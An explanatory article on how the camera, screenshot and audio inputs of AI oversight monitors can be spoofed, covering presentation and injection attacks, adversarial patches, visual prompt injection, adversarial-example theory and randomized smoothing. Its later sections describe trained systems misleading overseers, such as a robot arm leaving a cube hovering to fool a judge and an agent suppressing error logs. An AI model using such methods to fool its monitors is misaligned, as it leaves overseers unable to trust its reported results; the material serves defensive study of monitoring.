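# Spoofing the visual and audio inputs of AI oversight systems

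## What monitors see and how their inputs can be falsified

A monitor is a person or program that watches another system, such as a robot or an AI agent working on a computer, and flags, scores or blocks what it does. Some monitors watch people. Many monitoring programs read text logs, but a growing number use screenshots, camera video or sound, often through a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text. Spoofing means making a monitor receive or perceive something other than what happened. Examples include holding a photograph up to a camera, replacing a live feed with old footage, and adding a sticker that makes a model misread an otherwise genuine picture.

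The example used throughout is a robot arm instructed to put a cube in a tray while one fixed camera films it. Afterwards, a VLM reviews the video and answers only whether the cube is in the tray. This is the only check, so whatever the VLM answers is recorded as what happened.

### Four monitors

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was a computer-use agent, an AI agent that operates a computer by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or commands. Any web page it opened could contain a visual prompt injection, which is text or imagery in view that a model treats as an instruction. OpenAI therefore had a second model watch the same screen and pause the agent when it detected suspicious content. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), this monitor missed one of 77 injection attempts drawn from sessions with human testers and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless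 screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79% to 99% within a day. The 99% rate therefore probably describes attacks the developers had already studied, and the rate for new attacks might well be closer to 79%.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for desktop control by its Claude models, describes classifiers that scan the screenshots returned to the agent. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the agent to check whether the instruction came from the user.

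A visual judge is a vision-language model (VLM) or other image model that decides whether an outcome is successful, safe or permitted. Robotics laboratories use visual judges because reviewing every recording by hand costs too much, and the judges' answers can be used as training rewards or to trigger another attempt. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) gathered 2,197 attempts by real and simulated robot arms from 14 public sources, most of which used one fixed outside camera. It tested whether 13 models could tell if each attempt had succeeded when nobody was trying to fool them. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes a judge recognises and the share of failures it catches, so guessing scores 0.50. On assembly tasks, where success depends on whether small parts have made contact, no model scored above 0.60.

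A surveillance camera with person detection raises an alert when its software finds a human figure where none should be. Related software checks whether laboratory staff are wearing protective equipment. *A Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 conference paper by Soro, Potter and colleagues, reviews cameras in biosecurity laboratories and includes this example. It also describes how the company Flock Safety left at least sixty AI-enabled cameras open to the internet without a login, which let strangers watch live video, fetch up to thirty days of footage and change the settings. Soro and colleagues treat the danger to high-containment laboratories as plausible and do not claim to have shown how common it is.

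In a remote identity check, an applicant takes a selfie with a phone. The software compares it with an identity document and tries to detect whether a live person is in front of the camera. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested products that perform this second step, known as liveness detection. In one round, reported in Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, four systems stopped every attack. The median error rate on faces shown as printouts or on screens was 2%, but one system's was 88%. Results also differed markedly by type of phone. In a later round, results again varied widely between products, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, so a single figure for liveness detection in general means little.

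### From the scene to the verdict

In all these cases, an observation passes through four stages: the scene, the sensor, the transmitted or stored file, and the model's interpretation.

In the robot example, the scene is the arm, the cube and the tray. Falsifying it means changing what is in front of the camera, for instance by laying a photograph of a cube in the tray. Showing a false object, face or sound to a genuine sensor is called a presentation attack. Checking the footage for signs of editing would find nothing, because the camera is working normally and the footage is authentic.

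The next stage is the sensor, a fixed camera that records the tray from only one side. Glare, dirt or a shifted mount can hide the gap between the cube and the tray, and someone may cause any of these on purpose. Like a presentation attack, such interference reaches the monitor through the lens, but it doesn't require a false object in view.

The recording then crosses a network or is stored on a disk. An injection attack, which is different from prompt injection, replaces the sensor's data with false data before it reaches the monitor. In the tray example, someone might replace the recording of today's failed run with one of yesterday's successful run. Soro and colleagues recount that the security company Forescout demonstrated this kind of attack in 2019 by playing recorded footage in place of the live feed from a camera that sent its video unencrypted.

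Legitimate software can also alter a screenshot before the model receives it. In the setup that Anthropic documents, the agent has no direct access to the display. The developer's application captures the screen, may shrink the image, and passes it on. Small text can become illegible in the process, but Claude has a zoom command for inspecting a region at full resolution.

Last, the model has to interpret the image. It can output "in the tray" even when the image is authentic and clearly shows a cube lying beside the tray. Such a misinterpretation may be the model's own mistake, or someone may have caused it deliberately. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it, often with little visible change. An adversarial patch confines the alteration to one image region or printed pattern, designed to make a model misread the scene around it. Leaving a note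 on the table with the words "the task is complete" would be a visual prompt injection.

An attacker can act at one stage and cause an error at another. A camera may accurately record a printed pattern on the tray, and the file may arrive intact, but the model still misinterprets the image. This matters to defenders because a check at the wrong stage may have nothing to detect. Security Magazine notes that liveness controls in identity checks address spoofing at the point of capture, which injected images bypass. The US standards body NIST added controls for injection attacks in the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines, and certification has begun to follow, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (July 2026). Chu (2026) argues something similar about the software layers of an agent in *A Systematic Survey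 of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, though the survey leaves out attacks on image models.

### Who can reach what

An outsider usually controls only part of the scene, such as a web page the agent will visit, an email, or a poster within the camera's view. A break-in or careless security gives them wider access. For example, anyone who found the open Flock cameras could reach stored footage and settings without going near the places the cameras filmed.

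The person being watched often has more access. An applicant in a remote identity check holds the phone, so they choose what is in front of the lens and may be able to interfere with the software that sends the picture. A visitor walking past a wall-mounted camera has no such control. The human operator of the robot arm has less control than the applicant but more than the visitor, and can move the camera or choose which recordings to hand in.

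The arm, which is the system being overseen, has to act in the scene to do its job. It moves the cube and can block the camera's view of it, but it normally has no access to the stored video. A computer-use agent's access to the recorded images depends largely on what takes the screenshots. Anthropic's documentation assigns that task to the developer's application. In OpenAI's sample code for its GPT-6 Astra model, the model writes Python that both operates the desktop and captures the screen. This lets the agent see what it is doing and is harmless in itself, but a monitor that relied on the same captures would be getting its evidence from the system it was supposed to check.

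OpenAI sorted Operator's risks in much the same way, by whether the website, the user or the model might be "misaligned". It counted the model's harmful mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient, as misalignment. Mistakes need separate treatment, because a wrong verdict does not show that anyone intended it.

### Deception, training pressure and poor visibility

A cube hovering just above the tray can look to a fixed camera as if it has landed. *RoboReward* (2026) documents a similar error by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. The model gave five out of five to a run whose final frame shows a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it.

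The arm may stop in that position because its controller has some representation of what the camera sees and chooses the pose to get a false verdict, which would be deliberate deception. Training could also produce the pose without any such aim. If the judge's scores serve as rewards, one overgenerous score makes the hovering pose slightly more likely next time, and many of them can turn it into a habit; *RoboReward* warns that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour. Or the arm may simply have failed and the camera had a bad angle.

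Poor visibility alone causes many errors. Navasardyan and colleagues note that the evidence of whether a gripper has closed may occupy a few dozen pixels in a shot framed to show the whole workspace. Cropping the image to the relevant region raised the best judge's score by 2.3 points without retraining. They also found that models leaned towards "success" when the evidence was ambiguous. Wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning, so more reasoning did not solve the problem. This bias could turn accidental poor visibility into training pressure to produce unclear images, because the judge would reward them.

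The screen may also not show an agent's mistakes clearly. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes agents that typed two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or edited a field inside a partly visible panel; such runs can look roughly correct on screen. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) showed five VLMs only the task and the final screenshot, and measured accuracies from 0.66 to 0.91 depending on the model and the operating system. Those models date from 2024 or before, but any later model would have some of the same difficulty, because some outcomes depend on system state that one screenshot cannot show.

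Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, give the example of edits that an agent never saved. Using a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, they found that a VLM judge accepted 15.4%, 27.9% and 24.8% of failed runs in three test environments. A verifier that could also open files and query databases accepted only 7.7% and 13.9% in the first two. Some of that improvement came from counting cases as rejections when the verifier gave no verdict, which happened in about a fifth of cases. Their method investigates an agent's claim that it has finished and never treats the claim as sufficient proof.

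A single recording will rarely show which explanation is right, but repeated trials can help. A bad camera angle should produce errors whether or not they benefit the arm, whereas training pressure should make ambiguous endings more common as training proceeds. Deliberate deception is harder to establish, and would require evidence that the behaviour changes with the information the system has about the camera.

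### Error rates

Suppose the arm makes 100 attempts, of which 80 succeed and 20 fail. The judge accepts 5 of the 20 failures, so its miss rate, the share of real failures or violations that the monitor accepts, is 25%. It also rejects 8 of the 80 successes, a false alarm rate of 10%. The judge is right 87 times in 100, which looks respectable even though it accepted a quarter of the failures.

Neither rate means much alone. RoboFAC-7B, a specialist model in *FailBench*, caught every failure in a set that contained only failures, but its balanced accuracy over the other sets was 0.51 because it answers "failure" to almost anything. Designers can trade one error for the other. In *VLAW* (2026), a robot judge that answered yes or no accepted too many failed runs, so the developers accepted a run only when the model put the probability of "yes" above 0.8. Wrongly accepted failures fell substantially,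 though a stricter threshold can also reject real successes.

When injections are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Operator's monitor flagged about 0.34% of harmless screens. If one screen in 10,000 contained an injection, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real injection.

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their stated goal. If somebody tampers with 40 failed runs and the judge accepts 12, the rate is 30%. But this judge already accepted 25% of failed runs without tampering, so the tampering may have added only five percentage points. Reporting a success rate without the miss rate on untampered runs can badly overstate an attack's effect.

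The attacker's success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. An attacker who makes ten tries at each of ten trays and succeeds once at each has succeeded in 10% of tries and at 100% of trays. The two rates also differ in practice. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* explains that Anthropic reports both for tests on 129 web environments with ten tries each.

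The names for these errors vary between fields. Sun and colleagues use "false positive" for what is called a miss above, because a "positive" in their tables is a successful run. Identity testers use the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER), which resembles a miss rate, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER), which measures how often genuine users are turned away.

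### Attacks on agents and attacks on monitors

Much of the published evidence on falsified screens concerns agents that act on what they see. It supports only indirect inferences about monitors, even though both may receive the same screenshot. A falsified screen that gets an agent to click a link may not fool the monitor, which is a different model asked to judge whether anything is wrong.

The Operator results show that an attack can fool the agent without fooling the monitor, or the reverse. The agent was susceptible in 23% of 31 test scenarios. OpenAI's reviewers considered only one of those cases truly concerning, and the monitor caught it. The monitor missed one of the 77 attempts in its own test set, but that attempt did not fool the agent. The two test sets differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. When OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to a newer model that May, the agent's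 susceptibility fell to 20%, while the monitor stayed the same.

Even a single judge's errors depend on more than the screenshot. *Vanguard* (2026) studies a system in which a small model proposes each step of a web task and a judge decides whether to accept it or call in a larger model. When the judge saw the screen, the history and the proposed action, the system got 66.6% of steps right. Adding the small model's reasoning lowered this to 62.5%, apparently because a fluent justification made wrong actions more convincing. Different models also make errors on different material. In *FailBench*, averaged across all pairs of judges, both judges were wrong on 28% of the recordings that at least one got wrong.

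Results on agents still provide some evidence about monitors. They show that an image can carry an attack into a model, and some attacks made with one model may also work against another if the agent and monitor share a base model or similar training. Tests of the whole product provide more direct evidence, but they measure the agent and its monitors together. In Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses*, an attacker that adapted over 100 attempts per environment succeeded 8.0% of the time against the Claude Opus 4.5 model alone and 1.4% against the model with improved safeguards. The drop shows that the safeguards stopped most of the attacks that would have worked on the agent. It does not show how often any one monitor missed an attack, or how often it would miss attacks designed to fool it.

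## Theory of small changes that mislead image models

To study adversarial examples formally, researchers choose a way to measure the size of a change and set a budget, the largest change allowed. An adversarial example is then a change within that budget that turns the model's output from right to wrong. For example, a faint change could make the judge answer "in the tray" for a clear picture of the cube beside the tray.

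### Measuring a change

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image models, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in all. Call this list x, with each value scaled to run from 0 to 1, and call the list of changes δ. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a successful attack by two conditions:

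- the answer c with the highest probability p(c | x + δ) is not the correct answer c*
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the budget. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. A common budget for small test images is 8/255, which lets every value change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a few large changes can use as much of the budget as many small ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a change with a Euclidean norm of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8.

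Neither norm measures what people notice. Shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance under both, though hardly anyone would see a difference.

A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly, both unaltered and under every change within the budget. Researchers cannot try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because an undiscovered attack might succeed on some of those images.

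### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely perceptible changes to a picture could make image networks misclassify it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that this happens because deep networks are too linear, whereas an early guess had been that they are too irregular.

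A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Suppose a score above zero means "in the tray". Someone who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that every change raises the score. With n inputs, an average absolute weight of m and a change of ε to each input, the score rises by ε × m × n.

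If a model has 10,000 inputs with an average absolute weight of 0.01, changing each input by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score adds only 0.0002 per input on average, but 2.0 in total. A picture that scored −1.5 would then score 0.5 and get the opposite answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.02 if the weights are all about equally large. A model can therefore cope well with camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

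Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear model that classified handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% on altered digits that people could still read easily. The researchers expected deep networks to have a similar weakness because engineers build them from parts that behave almost linearly, which makes them easier to train. Near any one picture, a network's score would behave roughly like a weighted sum. In their best-known example, changing each pixel value in a photograph by about one brightness step made a deep network misclassify it.

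This arithmetic is incomplete. A shift of 2.0 doesn't change the classification if the original score was −10, and the shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights don't shrink to compensate. The arithmetic also doesn't explain why deep networks fail to learn to resist small changes. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can in principle represent a function that resists them, but standard training doesn't require it to.

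The assumption of linearity is also doubtful. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks' outputs changed between original and altered pictures. The two pictures lay in different linear regions, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear account therefore can't be literally true. But a function with many bends can still rise steadily overall, so the sum may still roughly explain why many tiny changes matter.

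### Predictive features that people do not notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a rival account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any quantity a model can compute from a picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the right answer, and robust if it still correlates after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each picture. Many features are useful but not robust, and a model trained only for accuracy will use them, including patterns too faint for people to see.

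To test this, they took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and slightly altered each training picture until an existing model assigned it to a different category. They then relabelled the picture with that category, so a photograph that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "cat". When the target categories were random, a new model trained on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When all pictures from the same category were given the same wrong label, so that what a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, the new model still classified 43.7% correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

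This is strong evidence that the alterations contained real information about the categories. Similarly, the judge in the tray example may have learned to rely on a faint texture that accompanies successful runs in its training videos. If so, changing that texture would change its answer even if the cube stayed in place.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that their account doesn't cover every case. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%), then looked for alterations that exploit a flaw peculiar to one model. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and checked whether each successful alteration also changed the copies' outputs. With a budget of 1/255, 64% of successful alterations hardly affected the copies. At 8/255,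 the figure was 0.2%. Alterations made with small budgets seem to exploit many flaws peculiar to one model, while those made with larger budgets seem mostly to manipulate features that similar models share.

### Geometry, overlap and size

Newer work suggests further causes. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all pictures that a network confidently assigns to one category, and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, whose pictures have 3,072 values, they estimated about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one category vary in only about 10 to 20. A set that extends in so many directions fills nearly all of the space of possible pictures, so almost any picture lies close to it. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, showed the same pattern, and its set for a string of gibberish had as many directions as its set for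 "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had sets with fewer directions, but even the most resistant averaged about 250. This is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that shrinking the sets would make a network robust.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise because networks pack more features into their internal values than they can keep separate. When features overlap, small changes to many of them can add up to a large change in another, much as in the linear sum. In toy networks, more overlap made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. The evidence from a full-sized image network was only indirect, because nobody can yet control overlap there. Gorton and Lewis also write that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely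 accepted.

Other theoretical results concern how large a network must be to give stable answers. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved a conjecture about the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. If a two-layer network with m neurons fits n noisy labels, this rate must be at least of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the neurons therefore halves the minimum. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a related requirement for classifiers. To fit the training data and remain stable, they need a number of parameters on the order of the number of training examples times the number of input values. Both results set only minimums, so a network that meets them can still be fragile.

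### Why alterations transfer

An attacker with white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals, can calculate which changes do the most damage. Outsiders usually have only black-box access to a monitor, but they may still succeed through transfer, in which a change made using one model also misleads a different model. Szegedy and colleagues found that the same change could mislead a network trained on a different subset of the data.

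Goodfellow and colleagues argued that changes transfer between models because they line up with a model's weights, and models trained for the same task learn similar weights. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that later work found this alignment did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The feature account explains transfer better, because two models that learn the same faint but predictive patterns will both fail when someone alters those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures also tended to be misled most often by alterations made with the original model.

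*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof for the simple case of two networks that compute exactly the same function but encode pictures differently inside. Any change to the picture must affect both equally, because their outputs agree on every input. A change made directly to one network's internal code generally fails when applied to the other's. If the codes have 1,000 dimensions and the second is a random rotation of the first, the effect that carries over averages about 2.5% of the original size and is as likely to help as to harm.

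Real models never match exactly, so the proof explains why transfer can happen but doesn't predict how often it will. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that many VLMs process a picture more like a change to their internal representations than like ordinary input, which would make image attacks transfer less readily between them. This is a hypothesis, and measurements on commercial models are a better guide to how often attacks transfer. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes earlier research which found that, even among ordinary image models, it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular alteration will work on an unseen target.

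### Surviving a change of view

So far the attacker has changed the image file itself. A printed pattern reaches the model through a camera, which records it differently each time. In the linear illustration, the attack worked because each change matched the sign of its weight. If the camera moves slightly, the changes land on different inputs, many of the signs no longer match, and most of the effect can cancel out. Distance also blurs fine detail, and changes in lighting shift all the values at once.

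Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore measured success as the share of views, across a range of angles, distances, lighting and camera noise, in which the model produced the attacker's chosen label. A pattern designed for a single view can score perfectly on that view but poorly across the range. They designed theirs for the whole range, with white-box access to the model, and had two objects 3D-printed. Of 100 photographs of a turtle, the model classified 82 as a rifle, 16 as something else incorrect and 2 correctly. For a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso, the figures were 59, 31 and 10.

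Misleading a model under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger and more visible change. A fixed camera like the one over the tray presents a narrow range. Moving it or adding a second one would make a pattern harder to design and probably easier for people to spot.

### A guarantee from added noise

Testing can show only that particular attacks failed. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every change below a certain size. The method makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer.

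Cohen and colleagues proved that this most common answer stays the same for every change δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

R is the guaranteed radius. The noise added to each value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. pA is the probability that the model gives its most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the number that a standard normal variable falls below 90% of the time.

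The proof considers the worst model consistent with the known probabilities, here for the case of two possible answers. Altering the picture by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all models that give the original answer with probability pA, the one whose probability drops most after this shift divides the possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Even for that model, the original answer keeps a majority as long as δ is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(pA), which equals R when pB = 1 − pA. The two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, although a particular model may withstand larger changes. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with the first provably optimal one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses their formula, which works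 for any classifier.

For σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −1.28, so the radius R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. A change of this size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, alters each value by 0.32/√150,528, or about 0.0008, which is about a fifth of one brightness step. An even spread gives the largest possible average change per value for this radius. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 12, some 38 times the radius.

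A patch is much too large a change for this guarantee to cover. One that covers 5% of the picture and changes each value there by 0.5 has a Euclidean size of about 43. The theorem offers no protection against such a patch, though the patch might still fail. The guarantee also doesn't protect against replaced footage. If somebody substitutes yesterday's successful run, the judge may answer "in the tray" with a large radius, and the guarantee will be valid but apply to the wrong recording.

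Noise at σ = 0.25 typically changes each value by about 64 brightness steps, which could hide a narrow gap between cube and tray. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a cautious lower limit from 100,000 noisy copies per picture, which would be impractical with a large VLM. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies can be enough, with little loss. They also extend the guarantee to written answers by using a second model to group answers with the same meaning, a step that isn't needed for a judge that answers only yes or no. Their proof assumes that the second model errs less than half the time and equally often in both directions, and it covers only changes to the image.

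### What the owner of a monitor can use

The owner of the tray camera can conclude from a certificate only that if somebody altered the picture by less than R, the alteration did not change the smoothed judge's answer, not that the answer is right. A judge that consistently mistakes a hovering cube for a landed one can have a large certified radius for that wrong answer. The definition of an adversarial example also assumes that the unaltered picture has a correct answer, but it may not have one when the only camera can't see the gap.

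An attacker may only need to make the smoothing procedure abstain, rather than give a wrong answer. The procedure abstains when the votes are too close, and Cohen and colleagues note that changes slightly smaller than the radius could force frequent abstentions. The owner would then have to decide whether to stop the robot, call a person or let the run through when the procedure abstains.

The theory gives good reason not to treat accuracy on ordinary pictures as evidence that a model resists attack. It also suggests that keeping the model secret is weak protection, and that a second judge with similar training may fail on the same alteration. It doesn't show how likely any of this is for a particular product, because the explanations are incomplete and it is hard to predict whether an alteration that fools one model will fool another.

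The theory also doesn't determine the right budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change the image. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of a system and an attacker that fit those rules. Faint changes matter most when the attacker can edit the file and expects a person to look at it. An attacker who can put a photograph of a cube in the tray, or who knows that nobody reviews the recordings, has no reason to stay within a fifth of a brightness step.

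## Theory of systems that influence what their overseers observe

Training can lead a system to mislead its monitor even without an attacker, as with the arm that learns to leave the cube hovering. The theory concerns when training creates pressure to mislead and whether better evidence can remove it.

### True and observed reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish two kinds of reward. The true reward R(s) measures how good a state of the world s is by the designers' standards. The observed reward R̂(s) is the number the system receives. A corruption function C connects them:

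R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s))

Where the channel works properly, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so in that state Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. In the tray example, the hovering cube has a true reward of 0, but the judge answers "yes", so the observed reward is 1.

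Corruption is harder to deal with than random noise, which averages out over many attempts. The hovering pose misleads the judge the same way every time, and the arm can keep returning to it. Everitt and colleagues cite a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race.

They prove that no system can reliably overcome corruption without some assumption about how the channel fails. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1. For every possible world, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but a different corruption function produces the same readings. The system can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Every policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore has a worst-case shortfall at least half that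 of the worst possible policy.

Modest assumptions about the environment don't prevent failure either. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds with n risky states, of which at most two are corrupt and most of the others are good. Even a system that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can settle permanently in a corrupt state, with an average shortfall of 1 − 1/n, or 0.9 for ten risky states. Because the system learns about each state only by visiting it, it never gets evidence that an inflated reading is wrong.

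### Feedback from a partial view

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies one source of corruption, an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two runs, and the training process infers a reward from many such choices. The standard method assumes that they see everything relevant. Lang and colleagues instead assume that the evaluator forms a belief about what happened from limited observations and judges each run by its expected value under that belief. Training then favours the policy with the highest apparent value, J_obs, which may not have the highest true value, J.

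A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the reverse. If E⁺ and E⁻ are the averages of these errors over a policy's runs, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and J are both lower, meaning that it gives up real performance while making its good work easier to see. For example, a robot arm would be overjustifying if it held every cube up to the camera before placing it and so placed fewer cubes.

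The main theorem compares a policy that is truly best with one that looks best, where neither is best on both measures. The second policy has a lower J and a higher J_obs, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. This means that E⁺ is higher (deceptive inflation), E⁻ is lower (overjustification), or both. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee deceptive inflation.

Some invented numbers show the effect. Two controllers for the robot arm make 100 attempts each, and a success is worth 1.

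| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 70 | 40 |
| Attempts that look successful | 70 | 90 |
| Failures that look successful | 0 | 50 |
| J | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| J_obs | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Judge's miss rate | 0 of 30 (0%) | 50 of 60 (83%) |

Anyone who chooses by the judge's verdicts will choose B and lose 30 successes in every 100 attempts. B shows deceptive inflation relative to A, even if neither controller represents the camera internally. An owner who measured the judge's miss rate only on A's attempts would think the judge perfect, but training could then lead to B. Benchmarks that score judges on fixed recordings, as *FailBench* does, can't detect this kind of change.

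The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, and that the evaluator is more likely to choose the better-looking run when the apparent difference is larger. It also assumes that training ignores the evaluator's limited view, has unlimited comparisons, and finds the policy with the highest apparent value. Real training never gets that far, so the theorem shows the direction of the training pressure but not its strength. The theorem does not cover systems that directly tell the evaluator how their work went. Lang and colleagues consider their model of human choice optimistic and expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad.

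In one simulation, an agent installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may never have tried to install it, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error. When the evaluator thought hidden errors were unlikely enough, the agent learned to hide them, and this change happened exactly where the theory predicted. Suspicion also caused problems. In a second example, the evaluator took silence to mean skipped work, which led the agent to produce long logs that the evaluator would have preferred not to read.

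When given information about what the evaluator could see, the training process produced the best policy in three of four simulated cases, whereas the standard method failed in all four. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the remaining case, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices couldn't show how much they valued an installation with errors suppressed compared with one without.

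### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) described a more extreme version in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In this thought experiment, an AI protects a diamond in a "SmartVault" by operating traps and other controls too complicated for the owners to follow. The owners watch through cameras, and the AI can predict exactly what the cameras will show. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* restates the problem as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond stays in the vault from those in which it only appears to stay because someone has tampered with the cameras or substituted a fake.

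The AI's internal state may contain the answer even when the footage doesn't. The owners therefore train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about what the AI predicts, using cases where they are confident of the answer. They want a "direct translator", which reports what the AI predicts will really happen. They might instead get a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would conclude. As ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates, both say the diamond is on its pedestal when it is there and the footage shows it. If the diamond has gone but the footage still shows it, the translator says it has gone and the simulator says it is still there.

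The translator and the simulator give the same answers in every case that people understand correctly, so good performance in training doesn't show which one the owners have. If the owners unknowingly label some tampered cases "yes", the simulator will score higher than the translator. One proposal was to favour reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator's answers depend on facts that the footage doesn't reveal. ARC replied that a reporter could get the same variety by choosing at random among the situations that fit the footage.

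When ARC invited solutions in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, it could describe a case in which each training strategy it had considered would fail. It added that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

### Adding sensors and experiments

Adding another camera is an obvious remedy, and Everitt and colleagues prove that a similar one works under certain conditions. Suppose the system can learn a state's reward from several vantage points, at most q of which are corrupt, and the others report either the true reward or nothing. The system can then recover the true reward if a vantage point that reports a reward for that state is known to be safe, or if more than 2q vantage points report one, because most of those reports must be correct. The second condition requires at least three reports if one vantage point is corrupt, and five if two are.

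Their vantage points are states of the world, but the same counting applies to cameras. The difficulty is knowing q. Three cameras on the same side of the tray would all miss the gap beneath a hovering cube, so a vote among them would be no better than one camera's verdict. A camera above the tray might add much more than several at the side.

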